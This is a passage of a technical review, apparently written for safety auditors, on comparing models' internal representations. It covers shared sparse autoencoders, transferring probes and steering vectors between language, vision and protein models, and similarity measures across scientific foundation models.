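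SharedSAE also reconstructs each model from the other's code. To go from A to B, it multiplies A's code by 300 ÷ 5 = 60, which gives (180, 240, 0), and passes the result to B's decoder. B's own code had twice as much "year" as "number", but the rescaled code has a lower ratio of "year" to "number". The reconstruction of B will therefore probably be worse, and training will push the encoders towards similar proportions.

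In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all the models. If model B selects alone, it picks "year" and "quotation", so model A loses "number", its strongest latent, and reconstructs its activation badly. Over many steps, this trains each encoder to select latents that work for every model. This training also lets an auditor run the finished dictionary on a single model.

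Ognev and colleagues compared the explained variance of several dictionaries, averaged over the four models:

| Dictionary | Models select together | Each model selects alone | Reconstructing another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | | 0.831 | |
| SharedSAE | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.749 |
| Universal SAE | | 0.760 | 0.640 |
| SPARC | 0.732 | 0.613 | 0.663 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | | |

When each model selects alone, SharedSAE explains 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs do. Its reconstructions also preserve nearly all of the models' ability to predict the next token. The low averages for SPARC and the crosscoder come mostly from Gemma. The crosscoder scored 0.68 to 0.69 on the other three models and 0.23 on Gemma, so the comparison partly measures how well each design handles activations of very different sizes.

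### Shared and private parts

In all of these designs, each model has its own direction for a latent. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted directions that the models have in common. They first convert every model's activations to 768 numbers with a fixed random projection. One encoder, the same for all models, then produces a code z with at most 32 active latents out of 6,144. Each latent has a gate g between 0 and 1, which divides its strength between a shared decoder and a private decoder for model i:

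ĥ = D_shared(g × z) + D_i((1 − g) × z)

For example, a latent with strength 2 and a gate of 0.9 sends 1.8 to the shared decoder and 0.2 to the private one. The loss has four parts:

- the error of the full reconstruction
- the error of the shared part on its own, so that the private decoders don't take over
- a penalty when two models' shared codes differ on the same input
- the average of g(1 − g), which pushes each gate towards 0 or 1

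Zhu and Luo tested the method on image models. In the table, explained variance for the first three rows is averaged over models, and the ranges cover scores before and after undoing the projection. The range for CLIP covers two settings of the loss.

| Models | Both parts | Shared part only | Private part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, SigLIP, DINOv2 | 0.60 | 0.53–0.55 | 0.10–0.12 |
| ViT, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 | 0.63 | 0.58–0.59 | 0.11–0.12 |
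| All four | 0.62 | 0.54–0.55 | 0.15–0.16 |
| CLIP, added afterwards | 0.83 | 0.48–0.50 | not stated |

A dictionary with shared and private parts is attractive for auditing because it separates what a model has in common with others from what it doesn't. But the loss rewards the shared part for explaining as much as possible, so that part's high score doesn't show that the models are mostly alike. The split also depends on how heavily the loss weights the gates, and Zhu and Luo say there is no principled way to choose that weight.

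The shared codes were compared by searching for the same picture across models. With all four models, the right picture ranked first among about 5,000 pictures 3% of the time. That is far above chance, so the shared codes carry information across models, but it is much too low for an auditor to treat them as interchangeable.

For the CLIP test, Zhu and Luo froze the encoder, the gates and the shared decoder, and trained only a linear adapter for CLIP's activations and a private decoder. The total of 0.83 is higher than for any model in the original training, but the shared dictionary accounts for only about 0.5. The adapter may also have made the task easier, because the training loss compares the reconstruction with the adapter's output. The adapter can therefore reduce the error by producing outputs that are easy to reconstruct. A control with a random shared dictionary would show how much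 of the 0.5 depends on concepts that the other models had learned.

### Does training create the agreement?

All of these methods reward or require latents that work for several models, so the sharing that researchers report may partly result from the method. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and one of their experiments shows how serious it is. When they removed the cross-reconstruction loss from an earlier version of SharedSAE, the median correlation of a latent's strengths across models fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Yet the quality of each model's own reconstruction fell only from 94.5% to 94.3% of what separate SAEs achieve. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct the models almost equally well but give different estimates of how similar the models are.

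They reply mainly by letting each model select its latents alone, on text the dictionary has not seen. SPARC's median correlation then falls from 0.94 to zero, while SharedSAE's falls from 0.90 to 0.79. At each position, all four models have an average of 59 of their 128 selected latents in common, compared with about 3 by chance. Those 59 latents explain 0.725 of the variance, almost as much as each model's own 59 strongest latents (0.746).

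Those medians overstate the contrast with SPARC. SPARC's models agree on 49 of 128 latents at each position. Its median is zero because Gemma uses about 7,700 latents and other models use up to 31,000, many of which rarely fire and don't correlate. Ognev and colleagues also trained this copy of SPARC for only 8 passes through the data, while SharedSAE was trained until it stopped improving.

Having each model select alone doesn't remove the effect of training either. In half of SharedSAE's training steps, one model selected for the others, so the encoders had already been trained to agree. The test still shows that what they learned carries over to new text, including Wikipedia articles, where the median correlation was 0.72.

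In another control, the researchers fitted a linear map directly from one model's activations to another's. It explained 0.61 of the variance, compared with 0.73 for the shared code, but the shared code had the advantage of being rescaled at each position using the size of the target model's code. The researchers also built artificial models with 512 known concepts. When the models really shared these concepts, a shared dictionary recovered them as well as separate dictionaries with free matching did. This shows that forcing models to share latents can be harmless, but only when the models already have the concepts in common.

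The evidence that models share a latent's direction and effects is weaker than the evidence that they share its firing pattern. On SVCCA, which compares how the latents' directions are arranged, SharedSAE scored 0.34, against 0.17 with shuffled pairs. To test whether a latent has the same effect in different models, Ognev and colleagues added its direction to each model's activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, against zero for mismatched latents. The true agreement is probably higher, because this measure misses translations. For example, a latent for geological layers raised "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese words for the same thing in Qwen3. Still, the models share a latent's firing pattern much more reliably than its effects, and the researchers claim only partial agreement in function.

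For an auditor, the most worrying result may be how few differences SharedSAE found between the models. After checking the raw encoder outputs, Ognev and colleagues found that only 24 of its 32,768 latents respond in just one model. The four models may have almost everything in common, since all of them learned from human text. But the training objective also does little to reward a latent that helps only one model. Features unique to one model could be in the fifth of the variance that SharedSAE leaves unexplained, where a search through its latents would miss them.

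### The need for shared inputs

All of these designs train on inputs that every model can process, or on pairs of inputs that describe the same thing. SharedSAE requires the same text for every model, and the universal SAE requires the same image. SPARC comes closest to working across different kinds of data, but it relies on human-written image captions.

A joint dictionary trained on amino-acid strings and written descriptions of proteins would not learn where a protein model represents persuasion, if it does. Reconstruction error changes a latent's direction in a model's decoder only on inputs where the latent is active. Suppose researchers added ordinary text for the language model alone, and the dictionary learned a latent for persuasion from it. If that latent never fired on the shared protein data, its direction in the protein model's decoder would keep its initial value, which is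 usually random. The dictionary would list a "persuasion" entry for both models, but the entry would be meaningless for the protein model.

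## Moving probes and steering vectors between models

Moving a direction from one model to another is a harder test than matching latents, because the direction has to work in a model it didn't come from. An auditor could move a probe to find out whether the target model represents a concept, or move a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If the steering vector has the expected effect in the target, that is evidence that the direction plays a similar causal role in both models, which correlations between latents can't provide.

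### Two rules for moving a direction

To move a direction, the auditor first needs activation maps between the two models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted one map in each direction, using ordinary text without concept labels:

h_B ≈ M h_A + t

h_A ≈ N h_B + s

They fitted each map by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They fitted N separately rather than inverting M, which has no inverse when the models have different numbers of neurons.

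A steering vector δ is a change in an activation. When h_A becomes h_A + δ, the mapped activation changes by

(M(h_A + δ) + t) − (M h_A + t) = Mδ

so a steering vector moves by the forward map, and the offset t cancels.

A probe w gives each activation a score, w · h_A. To compute the same score from model B's activations, the auditor substitutes the reverse map:

w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B + s) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · s

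The last term is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect which inputs score higher. Multiplying a probe by the transpose of the reverse map therefore moves it to the other model.

Suppose model A has one neuron for French, with activation x, and one for dogs, with activation y. Where A has activations (x, y), model B has (x + y, y). In A, the direction (0, 1) is both the probe and the steering vector for dogs. In B, the steering rule gives (1, 1) and the probe rule gives (0, 1).

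| Input | Model A | Model B | Score from (0, 1) in B | Score from (1, 1) in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| English text about a dog | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| French text about a dog | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 1 | 4 |

As a probe, (1, 1) doesn't distinguish French text from English text about a dog. As a steering vector, (0, 1) also fails. Adding it to B's activation for French text gives (2, 1), which corresponds to (1, 1) in A, so it adds the dog feature but halves the French feature. Adding (1, 1) instead gives (3, 1), the activation for French text about a dog.

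If the forward map is a rotation, like those McCann fitted between seeds, the reverse map is its transpose, so the two rules give the same vector.

### Tests across three model families

Sadeghi and Becker tested the rules on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all tuned to follow instructions. Their main concepts were truthfulness, from true and false answers to questions, and sentiment, from positive and negative reviews. For each concept they computed a range of directions:

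w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, and Σ describes how much activations vary within each group. A small λ turns the direction away from this variation, while a very large λ gives Δμ.

The best probe was not the best steering vector in any of the three models. For truthfulness, when both directions disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally, a direction near the best probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as Δμ did. In Gemma, Δμ was a poor probe for truthfulness, scoring 0.60 where chance is 0.5, but it still steered the model.

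The researchers then moved each model's probe and Δμ into the other two models, using one rule for the probe and another for Δμ. They also tested a third concept, whether the model is unable to answer a trivia question.

| Concept | Moved probe: share of the target's own above-chance score | Moved Δμ: share of the target's own steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment | 86–91% | 65–93% |
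| Unable to answer | 89–96% | 30–79% |

Probes seem to move between models more reliably than steering vectors, but the probes' scores were close to the maximum, which makes their losses look small. On a scale that measures how far apart the two groups are, moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 65 to 79% of the separation, and they beat the steering vectors in 9 of 12 cases, compared with 11 on the original scale. All 12 cases involve the same three models, and nine of the cases were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

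Using the wrong rule did the most damage when Gemma was involved. Probes moved into Gemma with the steering rule kept between −10% and 17% of the above-chance score. Gemma's Δμ had almost no effect, or a slightly negative one, when moved into the other models with the probe rule. Between LLaMA and Qwen, the wrong rule usually did much less damage.

The sentiment vectors moved into Gemma also show that a transferred direction can work even when it isn't aligned with the target model's own. Their cosine similarities with Gemma's Δμ were −0.17 and −0.02, but they had 72% and 70% of its effect. Sadeghi and Becker think this is because most of Gemma's Δμ lies along directions unrelated to sentiment. An auditor who checked only the cosine similarity would have wrongly concluded that the transfer had failed.

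The steering vectors may have lost some of their effect because the maps were inaccurate. The maps were fitted on sentences from Wikipedia. They explained 48 to 70% of the variance on held-out Wikipedia sentences, but only 13 to 47% on the questions and reviews. If a map between two language models gets this much worse when the style of the text changes, a map fitted on protein data is unlikely to be accurate for concepts about people.

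### Stitching models from one family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, had already used the same two rules within families of language models. Stitching means running the early layers of one model, mapping the resulting activation into another model, and running that model's later layers on it. They fitted the forward and reverse maps together on web text, with a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back did not recover the original.

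When they started in GPT-2 small and finished in GPT-2 medium, the prediction error was 3.08, about the same as for the small model alone (3.07) and worse than for the medium one (2.77). Going from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to the 9-billion-parameter one gave an error of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

The two rules also tell an auditor how to move a whole SAE. Each latent reads the activation through a row of the encoder, like a probe, and writes to the reconstruction along a column of the decoder, like a steering vector. With z = ReLU(Uh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c in model A, the SAE for model B has

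U′ = UN, b′ = Us + b

D′ = MD, c′ = Mc + t

This gives model B a dictionary that already has labels. Chen and colleagues measured its quality without further training:

| SAE moved | Explained variance, original | Explained variance, moved | Added prediction error, original | Added prediction error, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70m to 160m | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
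| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The added error is how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. Even between two models of the same family, the moved SAE leaves 39 to 52% of the variance unexplained, partly because it can only use as many dimensions as the smaller model has. For the larger Pythia, though, an SAE trained from the moved one reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than one trained from scratch.

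Probes did better. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe trained on all of Pythia-70m's activations was about as accurate on activations mapped from Pythia-160m as a probe trained directly on Pythia-160m. Probes that used only a few SAE latents usually beat probes on random latents, but did badly on the datasets about code and language until the researchers retrained the probes.

Chen and colleagues computed steering vectors that make Gemma 2 answer English prompts in another language. The table gives the share of the 2B model's answers that were in the intended language, for some of the 20 languages they tested.

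| Language | 2B model's own vector | Vector moved from the 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% |
| French | 83% | 77% |
| Dutch | 67% | 64% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% |
| Polish | 62% | 18% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% |

Over all 20 languages, the averages are 54% and 29%, but most vectors either moved well or hardly worked at all. Vectors for languages that are more common in the web text used to fit the maps tended to move better. The simplest explanation is that the text had too little Latvian to fit the maps well for that language, though the two models may also represent rarer languages differently. Fitting a map on more Latvian text would help to decide between these explanations.

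The results in the other direction, from the 2B model to the 9B model, are harder to interpret. The 9B model's own vector for French worked only 9% of the time, while the one moved from the 2B model worked 69% of the time, probably because of a problem with some of the 9B model's own vectors.

Vectors for following formatting instructions also moved less well than those for common languages. Chen and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, which don't occur in web text. This again suggests that a map is unreliable for anything missing from the data used to fit it.

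They also found that latents for sentence structure moved fairly consistently, while latents for meaning tended to move either very well or very badly. One latent in GPT-2 small helps to switch off an attention head. After being moved to GPT-2 medium, it did the same for a head there, but it also had the opposite effect, which they couldn't explain. A correct label for its role in GPT-2 small would therefore have been incomplete in GPT-2 medium.

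### The linear transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) generalized this kind of result in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*. They proposed that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map approximately turns the activations at some layer of one into those at some layer of the other. A text model and a protein model share neither, so the hypothesis does not cover them.

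Their argument is similar to Peng and colleagues' extra hypothesis, in which both models give an input the same feature strengths and differ only in the features' directions. This doesn't guarantee an exact map, because superposition can blur two features together in the activations, and no linear map can restore the lost distinction.

Bello and colleagues tested the hypothesis by steering Gemma 2 9B with vectors from the 2B model. On most of their multiple-choice tasks, the moved vectors had effects close to those of the 9B model's own vectors. A vector that affects whether a chat model refuses requests also worked after the move. However, they computed each moved vector as Mδ + t, although the offset t should cancel. This adds the same offset to every moved vector, so a control that steers with t alone would be useful.

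Another piece of their evidence looks no better than chance. They fitted a linear map from the 16,384 decoder directions of an SAE for the 9B model to those of an SAE for the 2B model, and considered a total error of about 114 strong support. If the directions have length 1, as they usually do in such SAEs, predicting all zeros would give an error of √16,384 = 128. The 9B model's directions have 3,584 entries each, so fitting a map to unrelated directions would lower the error to about √(16,384 − 3,584) ≈ 113. The random matrices they used for comparison gave much larger errors, probably because those matrices had larger entries.

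Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, moved steering vectors between language models without comparing activations. A language model scores each possible next token using that token's unembedding vector. The researchers fitted a linear map between two models' unembedding vectors for 100,000 shared tokens and applied it to steering vectors from the models' middle layers. This can work because each layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it, so a direction that promotes certain words at the final layer may also promote them when added at an earlier one.

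Steering vectors moved between models within the same family, either Llama 3 or GPT-2, usually had similar effects to the originals. Some steered behaviours that would interest a safety auditor, such as sycophancy and survival instinct. But the method needs two models whose token vectors are arranged in similar ways. Models in the same family don't always meet this condition, as Lee and colleagues found when they compared Gemma 2 models.

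### From language models to vision models

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) also matched models by their outputs, but the models' training data differed much more. Their 19 image classifiers were trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 numbered categories, without any text. A language model can't process the photographs, so the researchers fitted their maps using each category's English name, which the language model can output as a word.

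To get a direction for each output t, they started with the vector uₜ that the model uses to score it. They then calculated how a small change at an earlier layer affects the final activation, and averaged this over many inputs. The result is a matrix J, called the average Jacobian, and

vₜ = Jᵀuₜ

is the direction at the earlier layer that raises the score of t the most. Like a probe, vₜ turns a change in the activation into a change in a score, so in general it should move by the probe rule. Murphy and Brostow used it for steering, which is consistent if the map is a rotation. They fitted a Procrustes rotation on some of the paired names and tested it on others.

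| Model that receives the vector | Paired names used for fitting | Held-out concepts | Measure | Moved vector | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 6,000 words | 300 | Word becomes the top prediction | 97–99.5% | 95% |
| Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images | 1,446 words | 12 | Names the new object | 87% | 99% |
| SDXL, which draws images from text | 6,980 words | 40 | Draws the new object | 55% | 89% |
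| ImageNet classifiers | 582–588 category names | 120 | Rise in the category's relative score | 3.10 | 13.5 |
| Language models, with vectors from ImageNet classifiers | 582–588 category names | 120 | Rise in the name's relative score | 3.11 | 15.7 |

When the researchers added the vector for "elephant" minus "dog" from a text-only Llama model to one half of a picture of two dogs, Qwen3-VL reported an elephant in that half. However, Qwen3-VL and SDXL both learned from paired images and text. Rotated GloVe vectors, which come only from counts of words that occur together, also worked 51% of the time in Qwen3-VL and 43% in SDXL. Much of the transfer therefore requires only rough information about which words are similar.

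The ImageNet classifiers are better evidence because they were not trained on text. A rise of 3.10 multiplies the odds of the category by about 20, and a rotation fitted on shuffled names had almost no effect. Transfer was positive in both directions for all 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model. But the effect was only 20 to 23% as strong as that of the receiving model's own vector, and the best unrestricted linear map reached only 23 to 27%. About two-thirds of the rise into the classifiers was shared with closely related categories. The intended category rose more than all of its relatives in 47% of tests, against 29% by chance. The vectors therefore transfer mostly information about the broad type, with some about the specific category.

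Although these classifiers never saw text, their training data reflects human language and choices. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database of English words, so the classifiers learned to divide up the world roughly as English does. People also chose what to photograph.

The method failed for image models that learned without such categories. Murphy and Brostow trained a simple classifier on top of DINOv2 and DINOv3 and compared its output directions with those of language models. The directions agreed less than they did when the image models had random weights. The image models' activations did resemble those of language models, so the failure concerns how the activations connect to named outputs. CLIP's image model lost most of its agreement with language models once the researchers removed the part that CLIP's text model could explain.

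Results for video are more encouraging. Eight video classifiers learned to label human actions with numbers, again without text. Rotations fitted on 318 actions were used to move vectors for the other 80 between classifiers with different architectures. On average, the moved vectors made the intended action the top prediction on about half of the clips or more. Murphy and Brostow compared how 40 actions are arranged in these classifiers and in language models, and found more agreement than expected by chance.

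A map can also move concepts unlike those used to fit it. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations between chat models on activations for 6,000 single words, excluding words for seven behavioural traits, and then used the rotations to move vectors for those traits. The moved vectors had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, so an auditor may not need a paired name for every concept she wants to move. But both models in each pair were language models and already represented the traits.

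### How far this is from a protein model

None of the experiments described here moves a probe or a steering vector into a model of proteins, DNA or molecules. The most distant transfer is between text and pictures or videos sorted into human categories, and it is weak. Murphy and Brostow also cite a 2026 study that steers specialised language models with vectors from other model families, but the specialised models still process text.

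To fit the map, an auditor would need matched pairs of directions from the two models. A protein model's outputs are about twenty amino acids, and their English names could provide such pairs. But after she subtracts the average direction, twenty directions span at most 19 dimensions, and the rotation discards any part of a language model's direction that lies outside those dimensions. A classifier that assigns proteins to hundreds of named families would give her more pairs, though all the names would be biological.

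She could instead fit a map on inputs that both models can read, such as strings of amino acids. Ridge regression then gives

M = C_BA (C_A + αI)⁻¹

where C_A is the covariance of the language model's activations on those inputs, C_BA is their covariance with the protein model's activations, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the language model's direction v for persuasion never varies on protein strings, then C_A v and C_BA v are both zero, and so is Mv. In practice it would vary a little for unrelated reasons, and Mv would be a small vector of noise. Researchers usually rescale a moved vector to a standard length before steering with it, which would turn the noise into a full-strength push with the label "persuasion".

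The protein model's predictions would probably change, so the auditor would have to compare that change with the effects of random directions and of maps fitted on shuffled pairs. Even if the change were larger than those effects, she would have trouble interpreting it, because nobody knows which amino acids a protein model should predict when it is steered toward persuasion. By contrast, Chen and colleagues could check whether an answer was in French, and Murphy and Brostow could check whether a model named an elephant.

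## Similarity among models of proteins, molecules and materials

If two protein models don't share features with each other, a protein model is unlikely to share features with a language model. Scientific models are also easier to compare with each other than with language models, because two protein models, for example, can take the same sequences as input.

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. Thirty-four are interatomic potentials, networks that read the 3D positions of atoms and predict energies and forces. Others read protein sequences, protein structures or molecules written as strings (in SMILES, a common notation, ethanol is CCO). The count slightly overstates the number of distinct models because it includes a random baseline and lists each of three language models three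 times, with different prompts or input formats.

The researchers ran the models on structures from five datasets and recorded the activations of each model's last hidden layer. They also estimated the intrinsic dimension of these activations, the smallest number of variables that could describe them.

| Dataset | Contents | Typical intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| QM9 | Small organic molecules, with at most nine atoms other than hydrogen | 5 |
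| OMol25 | Larger and more varied molecules, including some with metals | 10 |
| OMat24 | Inorganic materials, many far from equilibrium | 10 |
| sAlex | Inorganic crystals at equilibrium | 8 |
| RCSB | Protein structures from experiments | not stated |

### Measuring agreement between neighbourhoods

Their main measure was centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA), which Huh and colleagues introduced along with the Platonic representation hypothesis. It is high when two models agree on which inputs are most alike. Let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity of inputs i and j in model A, calculated as the dot product of their activations minus an average, and let Lᵢⱼ be the same for model B. Then

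CKNNA = Σ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sum in the numerator covers only pairs in which j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in both models. Each sum under the root covers the pairs that meet this condition in one of the models.

In an invented example with five molecules and k = 1, model A places phenol nearest to benzene, which also has a ring, and model B places it nearest to ethanol, which also has a hydroxyl group.

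| Molecule | Nearest in A | Similarity in A | Nearest in B | Similarity in B | Added to top sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methanol | ethanol | 0.6 | ethanol | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Ethanol | methanol | 0.6 | methanol | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Benzene | toluene | 0.6 | toluene | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Toluene | benzene | 0.6 | benzene | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Phenol | benzene | 0.5 | ethanol | 0.5 | 0 |

The numerator is 1.44. Each model's own sum is 4 × 0.36 + 0.25 = 1.69, so CKNNA is 1.44 / 1.69 = 0.85. If B had also placed phenol nearest to benzene, with the same similarity, the score would be 1.

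Edamadaka and colleagues used k = 25 and 50,000 structures, so a neighbour had to be among the closest 0.05%. This is a much finer test than the original on captioned pictures, where neighbours made up about 1% of the set. When they varied k from 2 to 2,500, the scores rose with k but the ranking of model pairs hardly changed. Like the original test, CKNNA compares whole spaces rather than individual features.

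### Where the models agree

On QM9, models that read the same kind of input were strongly aligned. Models that read strings were also aligned with models that read 3D coordinates, but less strongly. Edamadaka and colleagues note that these scores exceed the best scores between language and vision models. They attribute the alignment to the simplicity of QM9, whose molecules are all close to their lowest-energy shapes, so a string listing the atoms and bonds leaves out little. This comes close to the ideal case in Huh and colleagues' proof, in which every kind of data captures everything about what it describes.

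Models of protein sequences aligned with models of protein structures nearly twice as well as the best comparable pairs of small-molecule models aligned with each other. This fits other evidence that sequence models learn a good deal about how proteins fold.

The language models are the most relevant to an auditor. When they received molecules as SMILES strings, they aligned strongly with the chemical models that read strings, and they aligned with the interatomic potentials about as well as those chemical models did. When Qwen3 received lists of atomic coordinates, its representations were close to noise. In a sample output, it mistook the list of atoms for a badly formed SMILES string.

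A language model trained on the internet has probably seen many SMILES strings, so it already has something in common with the chemical models. Some of the agreement may also be superficial. Molecules with the same atoms tend to have similar strings and similar energies, so just counting each molecule's atoms might produce many of the same neighbours. The comparison included a random baseline but not an atom-count baseline. The language models' representations of QM9 also had a much higher intrinsic dimension than the chemical models' did, so they probably contain a lot that the chemical models' representations lack.

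### Convergence towards the best model

Edamadaka and colleagues also found that the more accurate an interatomic potential was, the more its representations resembled those of the most accurate model, UMA Medium. They measured accuracy by each model's error in predicting the energies of OMat24 materials, after subtracting the part that a linear model could predict from the elements alone. They interpret the result as convergence on a common representation of physical reality.

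The similarity could have two less exciting explanations. One is the choice of layer. The last hidden layer feeds directly into the prediction, so as models approach the correct energies, their last hidden layers would probably become more alike even if their earlier layers differed. This can't explain the agreement with string models, which didn't learn to predict energies.

The other explanation is training data. UMA learned partly from OMat24, and so did many of the models it was compared with. Learning from OMat24 should make a model both more accurate on such materials and more like UMA. In the same study, an eSEN model and an Equiformer V2 model that had both learned from OMat24 were more alike than two eSEN models that had learned from different datasets. Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia and Mamba also suggests that training data matter, since changing the architecture had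 little effect when the text stayed the same.

On QM9, models with lower errors again tended to have representations more similar to those of the best model. MACE-OFF was an exception. It predicted energies well, but its representations differed from those of other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it had found a local optimum that works for small molecules but generalises poorly, citing its weaker results on a broader benchmark. But MACE-OFF was also one of the few potentials trained only on molecules, so its training data could explain the difference.

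### Agreement on unfamiliar structures

Similarity means something different when the inputs are unlike anything the models have seen. Most of the interatomic potentials had learned from OMat24, while the large molecules in OMol25 were new to nearly all of them. To compare the two cases, Edamadaka and colleagues used information imbalance. For each input, they found its nearest neighbour in model A and looked up that neighbour's rank in model B:

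imbalance from A to B ≈ (2 / N) × average rank in B

where N is the number of inputs. If A's nearest neighbours are also B's, the imbalance is close to 0. If they are scattered at random in B, the average rank is about N/2 and the imbalance is about 1.

On the familiar materials, the weaker models differed from one another, as if each had learned a different partial solution. On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all pairs of models had low imbalance in both directions, although the models predicted energies much less accurately. They also grouped by architecture instead of by training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had collapsed onto similar representations that lack important chemical information.

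CKNNA, by contrast, was lower on the unfamiliar molecules. The two results are compatible. If a molecule's nearest neighbour in A ranks 200th out of 50,000 in B, it contributes an imbalance of only 0.008, but with k = 25 it adds nothing to the sum in CKNNA's numerator. The models therefore seem to share a rough arrangement of the unfamiliar molecules but disagree about which molecules are closest to each other. An analyst who used only one of the two measures could have reported either more agreement or less, depending on the measure.

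The evidence that the models share the same information is stronger than the evidence that they contain little of it. Imbalance compares two models with each other, so it can't measure how much chemical information either one contains. The large energy errors suggest that some information is missing, but the typical intrinsic dimension was about 10 for both OMol25 and OMat24, so the representations had not become simpler by that measure.

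Two models may mislead an auditor by looking similar only because both represent the input poorly. Most language models have had little training on amino-acid strings and might arrange them by length or by their most common letters. A protein model's activations also reflect length and composition, so the two models could have a fairly high similarity score without sharing any interesting feature. Before relying on the score, the auditor should check that each model can perform a useful task on the inputs.

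### From whole spaces to single latents

Similarity between whole spaces can also come from a single dominant direction. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) describes one in ESM-2, ESM-3 and ESM-C. In each model, the main axis of variation closely follows perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a protein's amino acids, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. Ordinary cellular proteins lie at one end of the axis and shuffled sequences at the other. The axis accounts for 54% of the variance in ESM-2 and 67% in ESM-3, though including shuffled sequences in the sample probably increased the variance along it. Two protein models could therefore score as similar on a global measure mainly because the same proteins have high perplexity in both.

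*Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* (Steenwyk, 2026) compared individual latents from SAEs trained on ESM-2 and ESM-3. ESM-2 reads only amino-acid sequences, while ESM-3 can also read structure tokens, symbols that describe a protein's shape. Between the two models, 78% of the latents converged, compared with 14.2% in a permutation test.

This share is much higher than the 30 to 42% that Paulo and Belrose found between two SAEs for the same language model, but the rule for a match seems to have been much looser. About one latent in seven passed it by chance, while almost no random pair would pass a cosine threshold of 0.7. The right comparison would be with a second SAE for ESM-2, matched by the same rule.

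The shared latents were also better at predicting functional sites, the parts of a protein that do its chemical work, scoring 0.925 against 0.661 for latents found in only one model (0.5 is chance). Steenwyk concludes that the shared latents account for nearly all the information about protein function in the two models. This conclusion depends on how the groups were compared. There are about three and a half times as many shared latents as unshared ones, so a predictor that could use all the shared latents would have an advantage.

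The ESM-3 latents that respond most to structure tokens matched ESM-2's latents better than ESM-3's other latents did, with a correlation of 0.54 against 0.45, and they were associated with more known biological functions. It seems that ESM-2 had already learned much of what the structure tokens describe, which agrees with the strong alignment between sequence and structure models in Edamadaka and colleagues' study. But ESM-3 does use the tokens. Most of the structural information enters through one attention head in the first layer, and disabling that head changed the predicted local structure at 40% of positions, compared with less than 17% for random heads in the same layer.

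Steenwyk also used steering and other interventions to show that the latents affect predictions, but this doesn't establish that matched latents have the same function in both models.

The two models also learned from much of the same data. Edamadaka and colleagues list UniRef50, a database that groups similar protein sequences into clusters, as training data for both, with experimentally determined structures added for ESM-3. *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge* reports that ESM-2 was trained on about 65 million distinct sequences from 43 million clusters. Both models learned to fill in hidden amino acids. Comparing them is therefore more like comparing Pythia and Mamba, which were trained on the same text, than comparing two models that learned the same biology independently.

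How a model reads a sequence does seem to matter. *Structural Locality Differentiates Residue-Tokenised Bidirectional and Causal Protein Language Model Families* compares SAEs for ESM-2, which reads a sequence in both directions, and RITA, which reads it from one end and predicts the next amino acid. At all nine depths tested, ESM-2's latents tended more than RITA's to respond to amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, and this held for different SAE seeds. The models differ in more than reading direction, so the cause isn't certain, but 78% is probably too high an estimate for protein models in general.

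### When protein models acquire concepts

Two models may represent the same concept at different depths, in which case an auditor who compares the wrong layers will miss it. Whitfield, Marty and colleagues (2026), in *High-resolution dissection of concept acquisition in different families of protein language models*, examined every layer of eight models from the ESM-2 and AMPLIFY families for 22 concepts from annotations of human proteins. Both families followed a similar order:

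- early layers best captured the physical and chemical properties of amino acids, and short sequence patterns
- the layers just after these captured local shapes such as helices
- middle layers captured whole domains

This order suggests where to look for a match, at least for biological concepts. It doesn't show that the models use the same directions, because researchers fit a separate probe to each model.

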